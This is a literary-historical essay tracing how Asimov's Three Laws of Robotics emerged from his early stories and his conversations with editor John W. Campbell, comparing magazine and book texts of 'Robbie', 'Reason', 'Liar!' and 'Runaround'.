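# The Origin of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and John W. Campbell's Role

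## Asimov, Campbell and the robot stories written before the laws

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are rules for fictional robots. A robot must not harm a human being (First Law), must obey human orders unless obeying would cause harm (Second Law), and must protect itself unless that would break either of the other two laws (Third Law). In Asimov's stories, engineers build the laws into each robot's "positronic brain", an imaginary device that serves as its mind, so the robot must follow them. All three laws first appeared together in March 1942, in the magazine story "Runaround", but Asimov traced them to a talk with his editor, John W. Campbell, on 23 December 1940. He had written two robot stories before that talk, and they are the best evidence of what he already had in mind.

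### The student and the editor

Asimov was a student in New York throughout this period. He had come from Russia as a small child and grew up in Brooklyn, where his father ran a candy store that also sold pulp magazines, which were cheap fiction monthlies. According to Kirkus Reviews, his father let him read the science fiction ones because he believed they were about science and therefore educational. Asimov finished a chemistry degree at Columbia in 1939 and a master's in 1941. His first professional sale, "Marooned off Vesta", came out in the March 1939 issue of *Amazing Stories*, when he was nineteen.

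Campbell was ten years older than Asimov. He had a degree in physics and was known as a writer both for galactic adventures under his own name and for moodier work as "Don A. Stuart". In September 1937 the publisher Street & Smith made him editor of *Astounding*, soon renamed *Astounding Science-Fiction*, and he held the job until he died in 1971. He mostly stopped writing fiction and gave his ideas to other writers. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Campbell, John W, Jr* calls the number of classics that grew out of his suggestions impossible to assess. One of Robert Heinlein's early novels is based on an unpublished Campbell novella. Asimov's most famous story, "Nightfall" (1941), also came largely from an idea of Campbell's, according to the same encyclopedia's *Asimov, Isaac*. So it would have been ordinary for Campbell to give Asimov the premise of a series.

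Asimov and Campbell first met on 21 June 1938. Asimov had brought a story, which Campbell rejected two days later, but kindly enough that Asimov wrote another and brought it in the following month. Living in New York was an advantage for a beginner. According to Gnome Press, a website about the small firm that later published Asimov's robot stories as a book, Campbell made time for local writers and gave them long critiques of the work he rejected. Once he started buying a writer's work, his suggestions became "more like commands". By December 1940 Asimov had been visiting Campbell for two and a half years.

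### Robots before Asimov

The word "robot" is almost exactly as old as Asimov. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek used it in his play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*, 1920). His brother Josef suggested the word, which comes from *robota*, meaning forced labour. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, dates the first use to a 1918 short story, but most accounts start with the play. In the play, Rossum finds a biological method of making artificial people and mass-produces them as servants. They rebel and wipe out humanity. Čapek's robots are made of a kind of flesh, and other people later applied the word to metal machines.

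Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) had supplied the plot in which a creature turns on its maker. In a passage that Clarke quotes, Asimov recalled that under the influence of Frankenstein and Rossum the magazines had only one robot plot, in which "robots were created and destroyed their creator". He grew tired of this plot. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), for example, machines smash buildings to rubble. The robot in Abner J. Gelula's "Automaton" (1931) desires its inventor's daughter and has to be destroyed. Harl Vincent's "Rex" (1934) is about a robot that takes over the world.

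But Asimov's account fits the magazines of his boyhood better than the ones he was writing for. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* finds little evidence of such hostility in the stories printed around 1940 and describes a shift toward sympathy from about 1935. In Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (September 1938), for instance, spacefaring robots discover that humans created them and bear the disappointment nobly. Asimov conceded part of this in his introduction to the 1982 collection *The Complete Robot*, where he described a second, much smaller class of story, "Robot-as-Pathos", in which cruel humans mistreat lovable robots.

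Friendly robots in fiction predate the pulps. Tik-Tok, a round copper man who runs on clockwork, has a leading part in two of L. Frank Baum's children's books about the land of Oz, *Ozma of Oz* from 1907 and *Tik-Tok of Oz* from 1914. In *Tik-Tok and the Three Laws of Robotics*, Abrahm and Kenter (1978) argued that he perfectly embodies all three laws. In their reading, he meets the First Law because he never hurts or threatens a human, and he beats off Dorothy's attackers with her dinner pail. He meets the Second by telling Dorothy that he is her obedient servant and will do whatever she commands, provided she keeps him wound up. He meets the Third when he warns the nomes, an underground people, that he will fight if they try to capture him, knowing that they will melt him if he loses. Abrahm and Kenter added that a robot who depends on people to wind him has his own reasons not to hurt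 them.

The case is entertaining but weaker than it looks. Any loyal servant in a children's book would pass most of these tests. The laws are also ranked, and the ranking only matters when two of them conflict. Abrahm and Kenter noted that no human in the Oz books gives Tik-Tok an order that would conflict with the First Law, so Baum's plots never test the ranking. They also avoided counting possible violations by classing many characters as nonhuman, including a queen whose commands he questions. The more interesting parallel is a remark they quoted from the 1914 book, where a powerful magician trusts Tik-Tok's word because "his machinery will not allow him to lie". That limit on his conduct comes from how he was built, which is much nearer to Asimov's idea than good behaviour is.

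Asimov named two stories as his models, and both reached newsstands in late 1938. In Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy", which Campbell printed in the December *Astounding*, a man marries a mechanical woman who proves an ideal wife. The other was "I, Robot", in the January 1939 *Amazing Stories*, by the brothers Earl and Otto Binder, who wrote as Eando Binder. It is narrated by a robot, Adam Link, whose inventor dies in an accident. The housekeeper thinks Link murdered him, and armed men hunt the robot. At the end Link prepares to switch himself off because his flight is putting other living creatures in danger.

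Readers liked Adam Link, and the Binders wrote nine more stories about him. In one of them, "Adam Link's Vengeance" (February 1940), he thinks, "A robot must never kill a human, of his own free will." This rule appeared in print ten months before Asimov and Campbell had their talk. It differs from the First Law because it covers only killing and leaves room for a robot acting under compulsion. Adam Link also reached this conviction himself, so he could presumably abandon it. Asimov certainly read the first Adam Link story, but he may not have read this one.

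### "Robbie"

Asimov met the Binders in May 1939 at a meeting of a science fiction club in Queens (sources give the 3rd or the 7th). According to his own records, he began writing his first robot story on 10 June. But he once wrote that he began it two months after reading "I, Robot", although the magazine had been out for about half a year by then, and elsewhere he said he started writing about robots in 1940. These slips are harmless, but much of the history of the laws depends on his memory.

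The story, "Robbie", is about a mute robot who works as nursemaid to a small girl, Gloria Weston. Her mother distrusts the arrangement and gets her husband to send Robbie back to the factory. The parents buy a collie to replace him, but Gloria still pines for him. Eventually her father arranges a tour of a robot factory where Robbie works on the assembly line. Gloria runs toward him into the path of a vehicle, and he saves her life.

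Asimov took "Robbie" to Campbell, who rejected it the same month because it was too much like "Helen O'Loy". Asimov's friend Frederik Pohl then acted briefly as his agent but could not sell it either. In October 1939 Pohl, who was not yet twenty, became editor of two low-budget magazines, and in March 1940 he bought the story for one of them. It appeared in the September 1940 *Super Science Stories* as "Strange Playfellow", a title Pohl chose and Asimov thought distasteful. RealClearBooks' *What Isaac Asimov Reveals About Living with A.I* (2025) dates publication to the spring, which is closer to when Pohl bought the story.

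Gloria's father defends Robbie to his wife by telling her that the robot's makers designed his whole mentality to be a child's companion. He says Robbie cannot be anything but "faithful and loving and kind", because he is a machine and "made so". In a 1969 magazine article that Abrahm and Kenter cited, Asimov pointed to this speech and said he'd had "a dim notion" of the laws when he wrote it.

Checking this requires the magazine text of September 1940, which includes the speech about Robbie being "made so" but does not mention the First Law. Asimov added that mention when he revised the story throughout for *I, Robot* (1950), his collection of robot stories. He also restored the title "Robbie", moved the action from 1982 to 1998, gave Robbie hands instead of tentacles, and renamed the manufacturer U.S. Robots to match the later stories.

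The difference has misled people. In the Gnome Press account, Campbell noticed a line about the First Law in "Strange Playfellow" and told Asimov that it implied two more. That cannot have happened as described, because the line did not exist until the 1950 revision. In the 1940 magazine version, a father explains why one robot, built for one job, is safe with his child. A reader could generalise from his explanation, but Asimov had not yet done so in writing.

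### "Reason"

Asimov had stopped writing about robots after Campbell's rejection. Seeing "Strange Playfellow" in print revived his interest, and he wrote "Reason" in October and November 1940. Campbell bought it on 22 November, a month before their conversation of 23 December. It was the third story he had bought from Asimov and the first for which he asked for no changes. "Reason" did not come out of the December conversation, although its publication in the April 1941 *Astounding* could suggest otherwise. Earlier chats in Campbell's office may have shaped it. Campbell had read both of Asimov's robot stories by the time the two men discussed rules, since he had seen "Robbie" in 1939.

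"Reason" is set on a space station that beams energy to the planets. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, supervise QT-1, or "Cutie", a new robot that reasons unusually well. Cutie concludes that the planets do not exist and that humans are inferior, short-lived creatures of no importance. It decides that the station's power source is the Master and that Cutie itself is his prophet. The other robots convert and stop taking human orders. Then a solar storm threatens to push the beam off target, which would incinerate populated areas. The men expect a catastrophe, but Cutie holds the beam perfectly steady, believing that it is keeping dials where the Master wants them. Powell and Donovan decide to let Cutie keep its religion because it is doing the work.

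Asimov later singled out a phrase in this story too, to the effect that robots are "guaranteed to be subordinate", as a hint of the Second Law. This is weaker evidence than the speech in "Robbie", because the phrase amounts to a promise of obedience that the robot breaks through most of the story with no ill effect on itself. If Asimov had a firm law of obedience in mind in November 1940, it is odd that he left it unstated in a story about a disobedient robot.

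Asimov seems to have felt the difficulty, because he revised "Reason" as well for the 1950 book. In the book text, Powell and Donovan work out that Cutie has been following the First and Second Laws all along without being aware of it. It kept them away from the controls because it knew at some level that it could run the beam more safely than they could. This later explanation doesn't hold up very well, since it requires Cutie to protect people on planets that it does not believe in. The book also puts "Runaround", which contains all three laws, ahead of "Reason", although Asimov wrote "Runaround" later. Gnome Press observes that the new order makes the laws look as if he had intended them from the start. A reader who knows only *I, Robot* will get the history wrong, because the First Law appears in the book's first story.

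### Safety as an engineering problem

Both hints, "made so" and "guaranteed", use the language of a manufacturer. Asimov explained the thinking behind them much later, in a 1980 essay quoted in Brown's (2012) *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death*. He wanted a robot to meet safety standards, "as any other machine should", rather than be sympathetic merely because it happened to be nice. His robots were therefore sympathetic "because they couldn't help it". In the passage quoted by Clarke, he described them as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers".

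Asimov differed from his models on this point. Helen O'Loy is loving and Adam Link is noble, but the reader has to take their character on trust. Rossum's robots show what happens when that trust is misplaced. Asimov reasoned that nobody sensible would sell a machine whose safety had to be taken on trust. He applied the same reasoning to ordinary tools, which should be safe to use, do their job unless that would endanger the user, and stay intact unless the job or somebody's safety requires otherwise. He therefore thought he deserved little praise for the laws, which he called "obvious from the start".

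It is harder to say how much of this engineering view Asimov had worked out by 1940. He stated it explicitly only decades later, when the laws were famous and he had explained them many times. In his 1982 introduction, he recalled sitting down in June 1939 to write a Robot-as-Pathos story, with a broken heart and a tearful reunion, and "Robbie" has both. The engineering view may have come to him while he was writing, as something for a harassed husband to say to his wife. But it was in print by September 1940, three months before Campbell listed any rules.

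## The conversation of December 1940 and the dispute over credit

Asimov, then twenty, visited Campbell on Monday 23 December 1940. Campbell had bought "Reason" a month earlier, and Asimov now wanted to write about a robot that could read minds. According to Kirkus Reviews, the two men discussed the consequences of such a machine, and Campbell described the rules that robots would have to follow. Asimov soon wrote the story, "Liar!", and Campbell published it in May 1941.

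Asimov gave this account in *In Memory Yet Green* (1979), the first volume of his autobiography. *Robots and Asimov's Three Laws* (2009), a blog post that summarises the passage, says he remembered Campbell producing the rules out of thin air and counting them off on his fingers. Asimov's book came out thirty-nine years after the conversation and eight years after Campbell's death.

### What Campbell said

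The novelist and critic Alexei Panshin quoted Campbell's words to Asimov, and the passage appears in *Alexei Panshin Sözleri ve Alıntıları*, a page of excerpts on the Turkish readers' site 1000Kitap. Campbell begins "Look, Asimov" and says robots have to follow three rules. First, "they can't do any harm to human beings"; second, "they have to obey orders without doing harm"; and third, "they have to protect themselves, without doing harm or proving disobedient".

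Campbell's version already contains most of what makes the Three Laws work, including their ranking. His robot would refuse an order to hit a bystander, because it has to obey only when obeying does no harm, but it would go into a furnace if ordered to, because it may not disobey to protect itself.

Campbell's version lacks the inaction clause, and this omission affects the other two rules as well as the first. In the finished laws, the Second and Third Laws give way whenever they conflict with the First, so they also give way to the duty to rescue people. Campbell's robot has no such duty. It could watch a child run in front of a vehicle and do nothing, and it would have to do nothing if its owner ordered it to stand still. It might have to stay put even without an order, because the third rule requires it to keep itself safe and standing by does no harm in the narrow sense. Robbie, who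 saves Gloria from this danger, would arguably be breaking the rules. Campbell may, however, have meant "harm" more broadly.

Few people can remember a speech word for word for thirty-nine years, and by 1979 Asimov had recited the finished laws so often that they could easily have influenced his memory of the rough ones. But if he had simply attributed the finished laws to Campbell, he would probably have included the inaction clause, which is half of the First Law. Its absence is a reason to think he remembered something real.

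### When he said it

The exact date suggests that Asimov was working from a written record, presumably the diary he had kept since his teens. A diary entry would be good evidence that he saw Campbell that Monday, but it would show that the three rules came up only if he had written them down too.

A year after the autobiography, Asimov gave a different impression in *The Word I Invented*, an essay published in the October 1980 *Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* and later in his collection *Counting the Eons*. The essay is written as questions and answers, and when one question raises whether he had the Three Laws in mind when he began writing about robots, he replies, "Only in a way". He quotes a line from each of his first three robot stories, then writes that the laws came together in their present wording only with "Runaround", because Campbell "quoted them to me". He wrote "Runaround"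 in October 1941. Taken literally, this puts Campbell's statement about ten months later than the autobiography does, and connects it with a different story.

The two accounts are not hard to reconcile. Campbell may have listed the rules in December and repeated them when Asimov needed all three. Or Asimov, writing a short answer in a column, may have skipped from Campbell's list to the story that first used all of it. He does not seem to have checked his old stories, since in the same essay he gave "Runaround" as the first appearance of the word "robotics", which he had already used in "Liar!".

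The published stories partly support the December date. In "Liar!", a robot may not injure a human even when another human orders it to, which amounts to Campbell's first rule and its priority over the second. Asimov put nothing so definite into "Reason", which he finished in November. But "Liar!" has no law of self-protection, so the stories are better evidence for a December conversation about harm and obedience than for one about all three rules.

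The date matters because a farce in the June 1941 issue of a rival magazine, *Fantastic Adventures*, also gave a robot three laws. The story was "Sidney, the Screwloose Robot", by William P. McGivern, a young staff writer. Sidney's inventors are short of money and need him to win a prize at a science convention. He must be industrious, efficient and useful, and these are "the three laws that are to govern your behavior". Instead, he is extraordinarily lazy, gets drunk on penetrating oil and falls in love with an inventor's sister.

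Steve Carper's *The First Three Laws of Robotics* (Black Gate, 2017) drew attention to the story. Carper suggested that Campbell might have seen it while checking the competition and then told Asimov to expand his First Law into three. He thought it equally possible that Asimov, who read everything in the field, had taken the idea himself. He called the suggestion heretical.

If the December date is right, the suggestion fails, because McGivern's story came out months after the conversation. If Campbell first listed the rules around the time of "Runaround", borrowing was possible, but the two sets of laws have little in common. Sidney's laws describe a good employee. They do not mention harm or self-protection, and none takes priority over another. Both sets contain three laws, but Asimov, a chemistry student, and Campbell, a physics graduate, already knew of Newton's three laws of motion.

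Carper also assumed that Asimov had already published a First Law that somebody could expand. On Black Gate he placed it in "Reason", and on his own website he moved it to the story later called "Robbie". The law did not appear in the magazine version of either story. The resemblance to McGivern is almost certainly a coincidence.

### Campbell's side

In the 1980 essay, Asimov wrote that it had always seemed to him that Campbell invented the laws. But whenever he "accused" Campbell of this, Campbell answered that they were already in Asimov's stories and that Asimov simply hadn't bothered to isolate them. "Perhaps he was right", Asimov added. The recurring argument seems to have been friendly.

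Later writers have tended to place Campbell's answer in the conversation itself. In *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, the novelist Greg Bear has Campbell presenting the rules already worked out in December 1940 and explaining that he had abstracted them from the stories. Brown has him writing down a list of rules that Asimov's robots obeyed. A reference article from EBSCO, an educational publisher, states that Campbell derived the laws from Asimov's stories. In the speech that Panshin quoted, however, Campbell tells Asimov what robots "have to follow" as advice for a story not yet written. He does not mention the two stories that Asimov had finished or say that he took the rules from them.

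Asimov's essay helps show whether Campbell could have found the rules in those two stories, because Asimov looked for hints of them himself. He offered the father's speech in "Robbie" about a machine that is "made so" for the First Law, and the line in "Reason" about robots guaranteed to be subordinate for the Second. His third example, from "Liar!", covers the same two laws, and he wrote that story after the conversation. He named no hint of the Third Law. He had no reason to leave one out, since a hint for each law would have made a neater answer and supported Campbell's version. Even his 1950 revision of "Reason" added only the First and Second Laws.

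The plots of "Robbie" and "Reason" don't contain the full, ranked set of laws. Robbie runs into danger to save a child, which shows that he puts her safety above his own but not that anybody built him to protect himself. The ranking of orders below safety is just as hard to find, since Cutie refuses orders out of religious conviction, not because obeying would hurt someone.

So Campbell could have got his first rule from "Robbie" and, on a generous reading, the bare idea of obedience from "Reason". He seems to have supplied the third rule and most of the ranking of the rules himself. But he may have meant more loosely that Asimov's stories only make sense if somebody designed the robots sensibly, and that a sensible designer would want all three rules. This is harder to refute, but it would be equally true of many other stories about well-made robots, so it gives Asimov in particular little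 credit.

All of this relies on Asimov's report of what Campbell thought. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists a 1993 volume of Campbell's letters with Asimov and the writer A. E. van Vogt, but Bear and the others who describe Campbell's view of the laws do not cite a letter for it. One statement of Campbell's own survives from the period, in "Robots and Planes", the editorial in the December 1944 issue of *Astounding*. The editorial is signed only "The Editor", but the issue's contents page names John W. Campbell, Jr. as editor.

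The subject was the German robot bomb, a small pilotless aircraft carrying explosives. Campbell called it "a low-grade idiot among robots" and remarked that it broke "all three of Asimov's 'Three Laws of Robotics'". It injured people, destroyed itself, and was too erratic for anyone to claim honestly that it obeyed orders. He listed self-destruction before disobedience, so he was evidently not thinking about the ranking of the laws. He also argued that the world was already full of robots that people did not recognise, such as telephone switchboards and the automatic pilots of heavy bombers. Their only intelligence was "secondhand", meaning that their designers had built it into them.

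The editorial is valuable because Campbell wrote it in 1944, when the laws had appeared in only a few magazine stories and were not yet famous. He called them Asimov's, which agrees with the answer Asimov later attributed to him. However, this is not strong evidence about who thought of them. Readers knew the laws from stories published under Asimov's name, so any editor would have called them Asimov's, whatever he had contributed himself.

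Campbell may also have been the first to print the laws' usual name, "Three Laws of Robotics". This editorial has the earliest use of the full phrase among the quotations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Law of Robotics*. "Runaround" has "three fundamental rules of Robotics", and a story of February 1944 has "First Law of Robotics". Campbell put the full phrase in quotation marks, so he presumably thought of it as Asimov's, and an earlier example may turn up.

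### Asimov's side

Asimov dedicated *I, Robot* (1950) to Campbell, "who godfathered the robots". The word fits, since a godfather sponsors someone else's child. But the dedication refers to the robots in general, and Campbell had earned it just by buying and encouraging so many of the stories, so it does not settle who thought of the laws.

Asimov's later statements differ on who deserves credit for the laws. Abrahm and Kenter quoted him as writing, of the time of "Runaround", "I had worked out my Three Laws of Robotics". Their notes trace this to "And It Will Serve Us Right", the April 1969 *Psychology Today* article that also contains his remark about a "dim notion". The words they quoted do not suggest that anyone helped him. In his autobiography ten years later, Asimov described Campbell listing the rules on his fingers. In the 1980 essay, he credited Campbell in one answer but also introduced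 the laws as "my Three Laws" and marveled at having invented the foundation of a science at twenty-one. In his 1982 introduction to *The Complete Robot*, he again wrote of "my" laws, which he had "listed" in "Runaround".

The 1980 essay contains both versions, so Asimov was not gradually changing his mind. He tended to write "my" when discussing the laws' fame and to mention Campbell when explaining their origin. An author can reasonably call something his own if he wrote it, published it and built a career on it, even if someone else suggested it. Only the phrase "worked out" seems at odds with the autobiography, and even that could describe turning Campbell's spoken rules into finished sentences.

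The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that Asimov and Campbell each essentially gave the other credit for the Three Laws. Several years after the conversation, Randall Garrett, a science fiction writer and friend of Asimov's, said that the laws had come out of a symbiotic partnership between the two men. Asimov adopted the idea enthusiastically.

Garrett was thirteen in December 1940, so he was interpreting other people's recollections. His interpretation is generous and has lasted. Clarke, for example, says Asimov formulated the laws in conjunction with Campbell. But "partnership" doesn't specify who did what. Panshin was more specific, writing in the passage on 1000Kitap that Campbell proposed the operating principles and Asimov gave them formal expression in his stories. This fits the reported speech better, although it omits the inaction clause, which concerns substance as well as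 form.

Asimov's comparison of the laws with the design of ordinary tools would make the question of credit less important. In November 1981, he wrote in the computer magazine *Compute!* that everyone is aware of the laws "subliminally" and that they had never been put into brief sentences "until I managed to do the job". He had already drawn the comparison in *The Rest of the Robots* (1964) where, as EBSCO reports, he pointed out that people build safeguards into everything from stairs and knives to steam engines, and reasoned that they would do the same with robots.

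If Asimov was right, anyone who had put a handle on a knife had already applied the ideas in the laws, and only the wording was left to credit. That makes his last remark odd, because only two years earlier he had described Campbell putting the laws into brief sentences aloud in front of him.

The comparison works well for the First Law and reasonably well for the Second. It is weaker for the Third, because a good hammer is sturdy but does nothing to protect itself. The ranking also works differently, because the designer of a fuse decides in advance that it should burn out to protect the house, while a robot has to work out for itself, on the spot, which rule should give way. The laws were also not obvious to professional writers of robot stories. Carper counted at least seventy robot stories in the pulps between the founding of *Amazing Stories* in 1926 and June 1941, and found only one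 set of three laws in them, Sidney's.

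## How the wording reached print in "Liar!" and "Runaround"

### "Liar!"

"Liar!" came out in May 1941, a month after "Reason", and was the first of Asimov's stories in which a character states a rule that binds every robot. In the story, the manufacturer has built a robot, RB-34 or "Herbie", that can read minds, and nobody knows why. Making one positronic brain takes 75,234 operations, so a mistake could easily occur. Only four people know about Herbie's ability: the director, Alfred Lanning; a mathematician, Peter Bogert; a young company officer, Milton Ashe; and Susan Calvin, the "robopsychologist", who studies how robots think.

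Herbie finds textbooks dull and prefers romantic novels. Calvin is secretly in love with Ashe, and Herbie tells her that Ashe loves her too. He tells Bogert that Lanning has resigned and that Bogert will be the next director. When the two men quarrel over mathematics, each believes Herbie has endorsed his work. Then Ashe mentions to Calvin that he is about to marry somebody else, and Calvin realises that Herbie has been lying.

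Calvin starts her explanation with the "fundamental law" that engineers impress on every positronic brain. In the 1941 Astounding text, Bogert recites it as "On no conditions is a human being to be injured in any way", even if another human directly orders it. Calvin asks whether hurt feelings count. An ordinary robot would never notice them, but Herbie sees every disappointment in advance, so he tells people what they want to hear.

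Bogert's sentence combines a ban on harm, which later became the First Law, with a statement that the ban overrides orders, which became the exception in the Second Law. It implies that robots normally obey orders but doesn't make this a rule. It also doesn't mention self-protection or harm that a robot allows through inaction.

The last omission is odd, because the ending depends on harm of that kind. Calvin orders Herbie to explain what went wrong in his assembly. He knows the answer but refuses to give it, because Lanning and Bogert would be humiliated to get it from a machine. He has already escaped one dilemma by staying silent, when the two men demanded to know whether Lanning had resigned and either answer would have hurt one of them. This time Calvin tells him that the men want the solution, so keeping it from them hurts them too. She repeats both halves of the dilemma until Herbie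 screams and collapses, permanently insane. Her argument counts silence as a way of injuring someone, so the plot already relied on something like the inaction clause, which Asimov had not yet written.

Asimov supplied it when he revised the story for *I, Robot* in 1950. The wikifiction blog post *Damned Lies and Robotics* (2021) compares the two versions and quotes the new passage. Calvin now asks about "the fundamental First Law of Robotics", and Bogert's answer includes harm "through inaction" but no longer mentions orders.

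The 1941 magazine version of "Liar!" had only half of the First Law and neither of the other two. Calvin never appeals to a duty to obey, and both sides of her dilemma concern hurting people. Readers of the book can easily assume that the story always had all three laws, because the name "First Law" implies others and "Runaround", three stories earlier, has already introduced the full set. Even wikifiction's account, which draws on the magazine version, uses the Second Law to explain Herbie's breakdown, as a clash between following one person's orders and sparing other people's feelings. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Laws of Robotics* is closer, though slightly generous, in crediting "Liar!" with the First Law alone.

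### "Runaround"

Asimov wrote "Runaround" in October 1941, and Campbell printed it in March 1942. In the story, Powell and Donovan, the engineers from "Reason", go to Mercury to see whether a company can reopen a mining station that an earlier expedition left ten years before. They have one modern robot, SPD-13, or "Speedy". The photocell banks that protect the station from the sun are failing, and the men need a kilogram of selenium to repair them. Donovan sends Speedy to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy hasn't come back, and Donovan's radio fixes show the robot circling the pool four times in two hours.

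The men can't fetch the selenium themselves, because their suits protect them for only twenty minutes in direct sunlight. In the lowest level of the station they find six huge old robots that walk only with a rider on their shoulders. They ride two through the mine tunnels to an exit about three miles from the pool. Speedy comes into view, staggering and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan. He seems to think they are all playing a game, and he runs away when Powell calls him.

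Sitting in the shadow of a cliff, Powell goes back to first principles. Rubin (2012), in *Vacation in the Golden Age, Episode 33*, part of a series on old issues of *Astounding*, quotes the three rules as the magazine printed them:

1. A robot is forbidden to injure people "under any conditions" and, "as a corollary", to let them be injured through its own inaction.
2. A robot must follow all orders from "qualified human beings", provided that they do not conflict with Rule 1.
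3. A robot must protect "his own existence", unless that conflicts with Rules 1 and 2.

Earlier rules override later ones, as in Campbell's list. But Rule 1 now covers inaction, so a robot ordered to stand still while a person is dying must disobey.

Powell counts the rules off on his gloved fingers, beginning with "Now, look". In Asimov's later account of their December 1940 conversation, Campbell also counted on his fingers and began with "Look". Asimov may have based Powell's manner on Campbell's, or the scene he wrote may have influenced how he remembered the conversation.

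### How Speedy gets stuck

Powell then explains how the rules work inside a robot. Each one sets up a "potential" in the positronic brain, a sort of pressure to act, and the robot follows the strongest one. An order normally creates a stronger potential than danger to the robot does. But Speedy is "as expensive as a battleship", so the manufacturer has strengthened Rule 3 in his model to make him unusually wary. Donovan also gave the order casually. He said they needed some selenium, told Speedy where it was, and told him to go and get it.

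Powell and Donovan work out that volcanic gas containing carbon monoxide is seeping out near the pool. This endangers Speedy, who is mostly iron, because carbon monoxide attacks iron. The nearer he gets to the pool, the more strongly Rule 3 pushes him back, until at a certain distance it exactly cancels the weak order. Powell adds that Speedy acts drunk because half the pathways in his brain are not working properly at this point of balance.

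Speedy circles the pool because the order and the danger balance at a fixed distance from it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the order pulls him toward the pool with a constant strength of 10, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 100 divided by his distance from the pool. At a distance of 20 the push is only 5, so he goes forward. At a distance of 5 it is 20, so he backs away. The two are equal at a distance of 10, so he drifts back to the circle of that radius from either side. If the push doubles, the radius grows to 20. If Donovan had made the order twice as strong instead, the radius would have shrunk to 5.

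The balance explains how far Speedy stays from the pool but not why he keeps circling it, since he could just as well stand still at that distance. Perhaps the drunkenness explains that too.

Donovan's first idea is to increase the danger. The station's laboratory has plenty of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated. The men go back for two large jars, and their robots throw these onto the hot ground behind Speedy. He bounds toward the men but soon slows down and drifts back. His circle moves outward, then returns to its old position as the gas disperses. Powell concludes that they can shift the balance between Rules 2 and 3 forever without freeing Speedy.

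That leaves Rule 1, so Powell decides to put himself in danger. When Donovan insists on a contest to decide who goes, Powell proposes a race to work out the cube of fourteen and immediately gives the answer, which he had worked out beforehand. He walks into the sunlight until he has gone too far to return by himself. Speedy backs away. Powell shouts that it is a matter of life or death, and Speedy takes one step forward and stops.

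Meanwhile, the old robot that Powell rode has started toward him without a rider, which it is not supposed to do. Powell orders it to stay away, but it keeps coming because he is in danger. Then Speedy recovers, grabs Powell and carries him into the shade. Donovan later sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and Speedy returns in just over forty-two minutes.

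The men would have died without the selenium, but Rule 1 didn't send Speedy into the pool at the start. Donovan had treated the errand as routine, so Speedy presumably had no idea that anybody's life depended on it. A robot can only act on the harm it knows about, and Herbie got into trouble in "Liar!" because he knew about too much of it.

A more serious difficulty with the rules is that Speedy could never have got stuck if their ranking were strict. Rule 3 applies only when it doesn't conflict with Rule 2, and he had an order, so he should have walked to the pool whatever the gas did to him. Asimov makes the plot work by treating the ranking of these two rules as a difference in strength, which a manufacturer can reduce and a careless speaker can reduce further. But in this story, the first to state the ranking in full, Rule 1 has absolute priority. Powell is confident that the other two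 rules "can't stand against it", and he turns out to be right even about Speedy, whose brain is half out of order.

### From rules to laws

The version most people know differs slightly from the one in the magazine. Under the standard First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law no longer requires the human beings giving orders to be qualified, and the Third Law refers to a robot protecting "its" existence instead of "his".

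Reference works often date this polished version too early, since Campbell's magazine printed different wording in 1942. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction presents it as the text of March 1942. Wikipedia's *Three Laws of Robotics* (2007), in an edition for schools, also connects it with the 1942 story and describes it as "quoted exactly". Clarke prints it under the heading "The 1940 Laws of Robotics", which puts it before either story. The online copy of "Runaround" in the ML Anthology, a library of texts on machine learning, is dated 1942 but has the later wording. Asimov made the same mistake in his 1980 essay.

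An undated recording of Asimov gives some support to the wording that Rubin quotes. In the recording, which opens HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), he recites the laws more or less from memory. He says a robot must obey orders from "qualified personnel" unless they violate "rule number one". Both phrases are close to the magazine's wording and absent from the standard version. He also justifies the third rule by calling a robot "an expensive piece of equipment", and expense is the reason for Speedy's excessive caution.

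The most important word that Asimov dropped is "qualified". The word would let a factory robot ignore a stranger who told it to walk into a furnace, whereas the standard version would make the robot obey as long as nobody got hurt. The magazine version doesn't specify who is qualified or who decides, so it would have needed more rules to be of much use. But it suits a machine that belongs to a company better than the standard version, which does little to protect the company's property from strangers' orders.

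Dropping the phrase "as a corollary" improved the wording. A corollary follows from a statement already made, but a duty to prevent injuries does not follow from a ban on causing them, since a person can avoid hitting anybody without ever helping anybody. The standard version includes both requirements without presenting one as a consequence of the other.

Bogert called his rule a "law" in 1941, Powell called his "rules" in 1942, and by February 1944, in "Catch That Rabbit", Asimov had returned to "law". The First Law quoted from that story in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is nearly the standard version, but it ends with a human being "injured" rather than coming to "harm". The term "law" and most of the First Law's final wording were therefore in print six years before the 1950 book.

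Asimov did not revise "Runaround" very thoroughly. In the later text, Powell still announces three "Rules of Robotics", recites them with references to the First and Second Law, and then goes back to talking about Rule 2 and Rule 3. He is a tired engineer on Mercury, going over from memory what he and Donovan both already know, and Donovan answers "Right!" after each rule. *I, Robot* turned this dialogue into something like an official document by printing the laws on their own page before the stories, as an extract from the fifty-sixth edition of an imaginary *Handbook of Robotics*, dated 2058.

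### The inaction clause

According to Wikipedia, which refers to his autobiography, Asimov added the inaction clause because of "The Latest Decalogue", a satirical poem by the Victorian writer Arthur Hugh Clough. Clough rewrote the Ten Commandments for respectable people who wanted to obey them to the letter without giving anything up. His version of the sixth reads: "Thou shalt not kill; but need'st not strive / Officiously to keep alive."

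The couplet is a joke about a real gap in the commandment, which does not forbid failing to help. Bogert's law of 1941 and Campbell's three rules have the same gap. The inaction clause closes it by making a failure to help a violation in itself.

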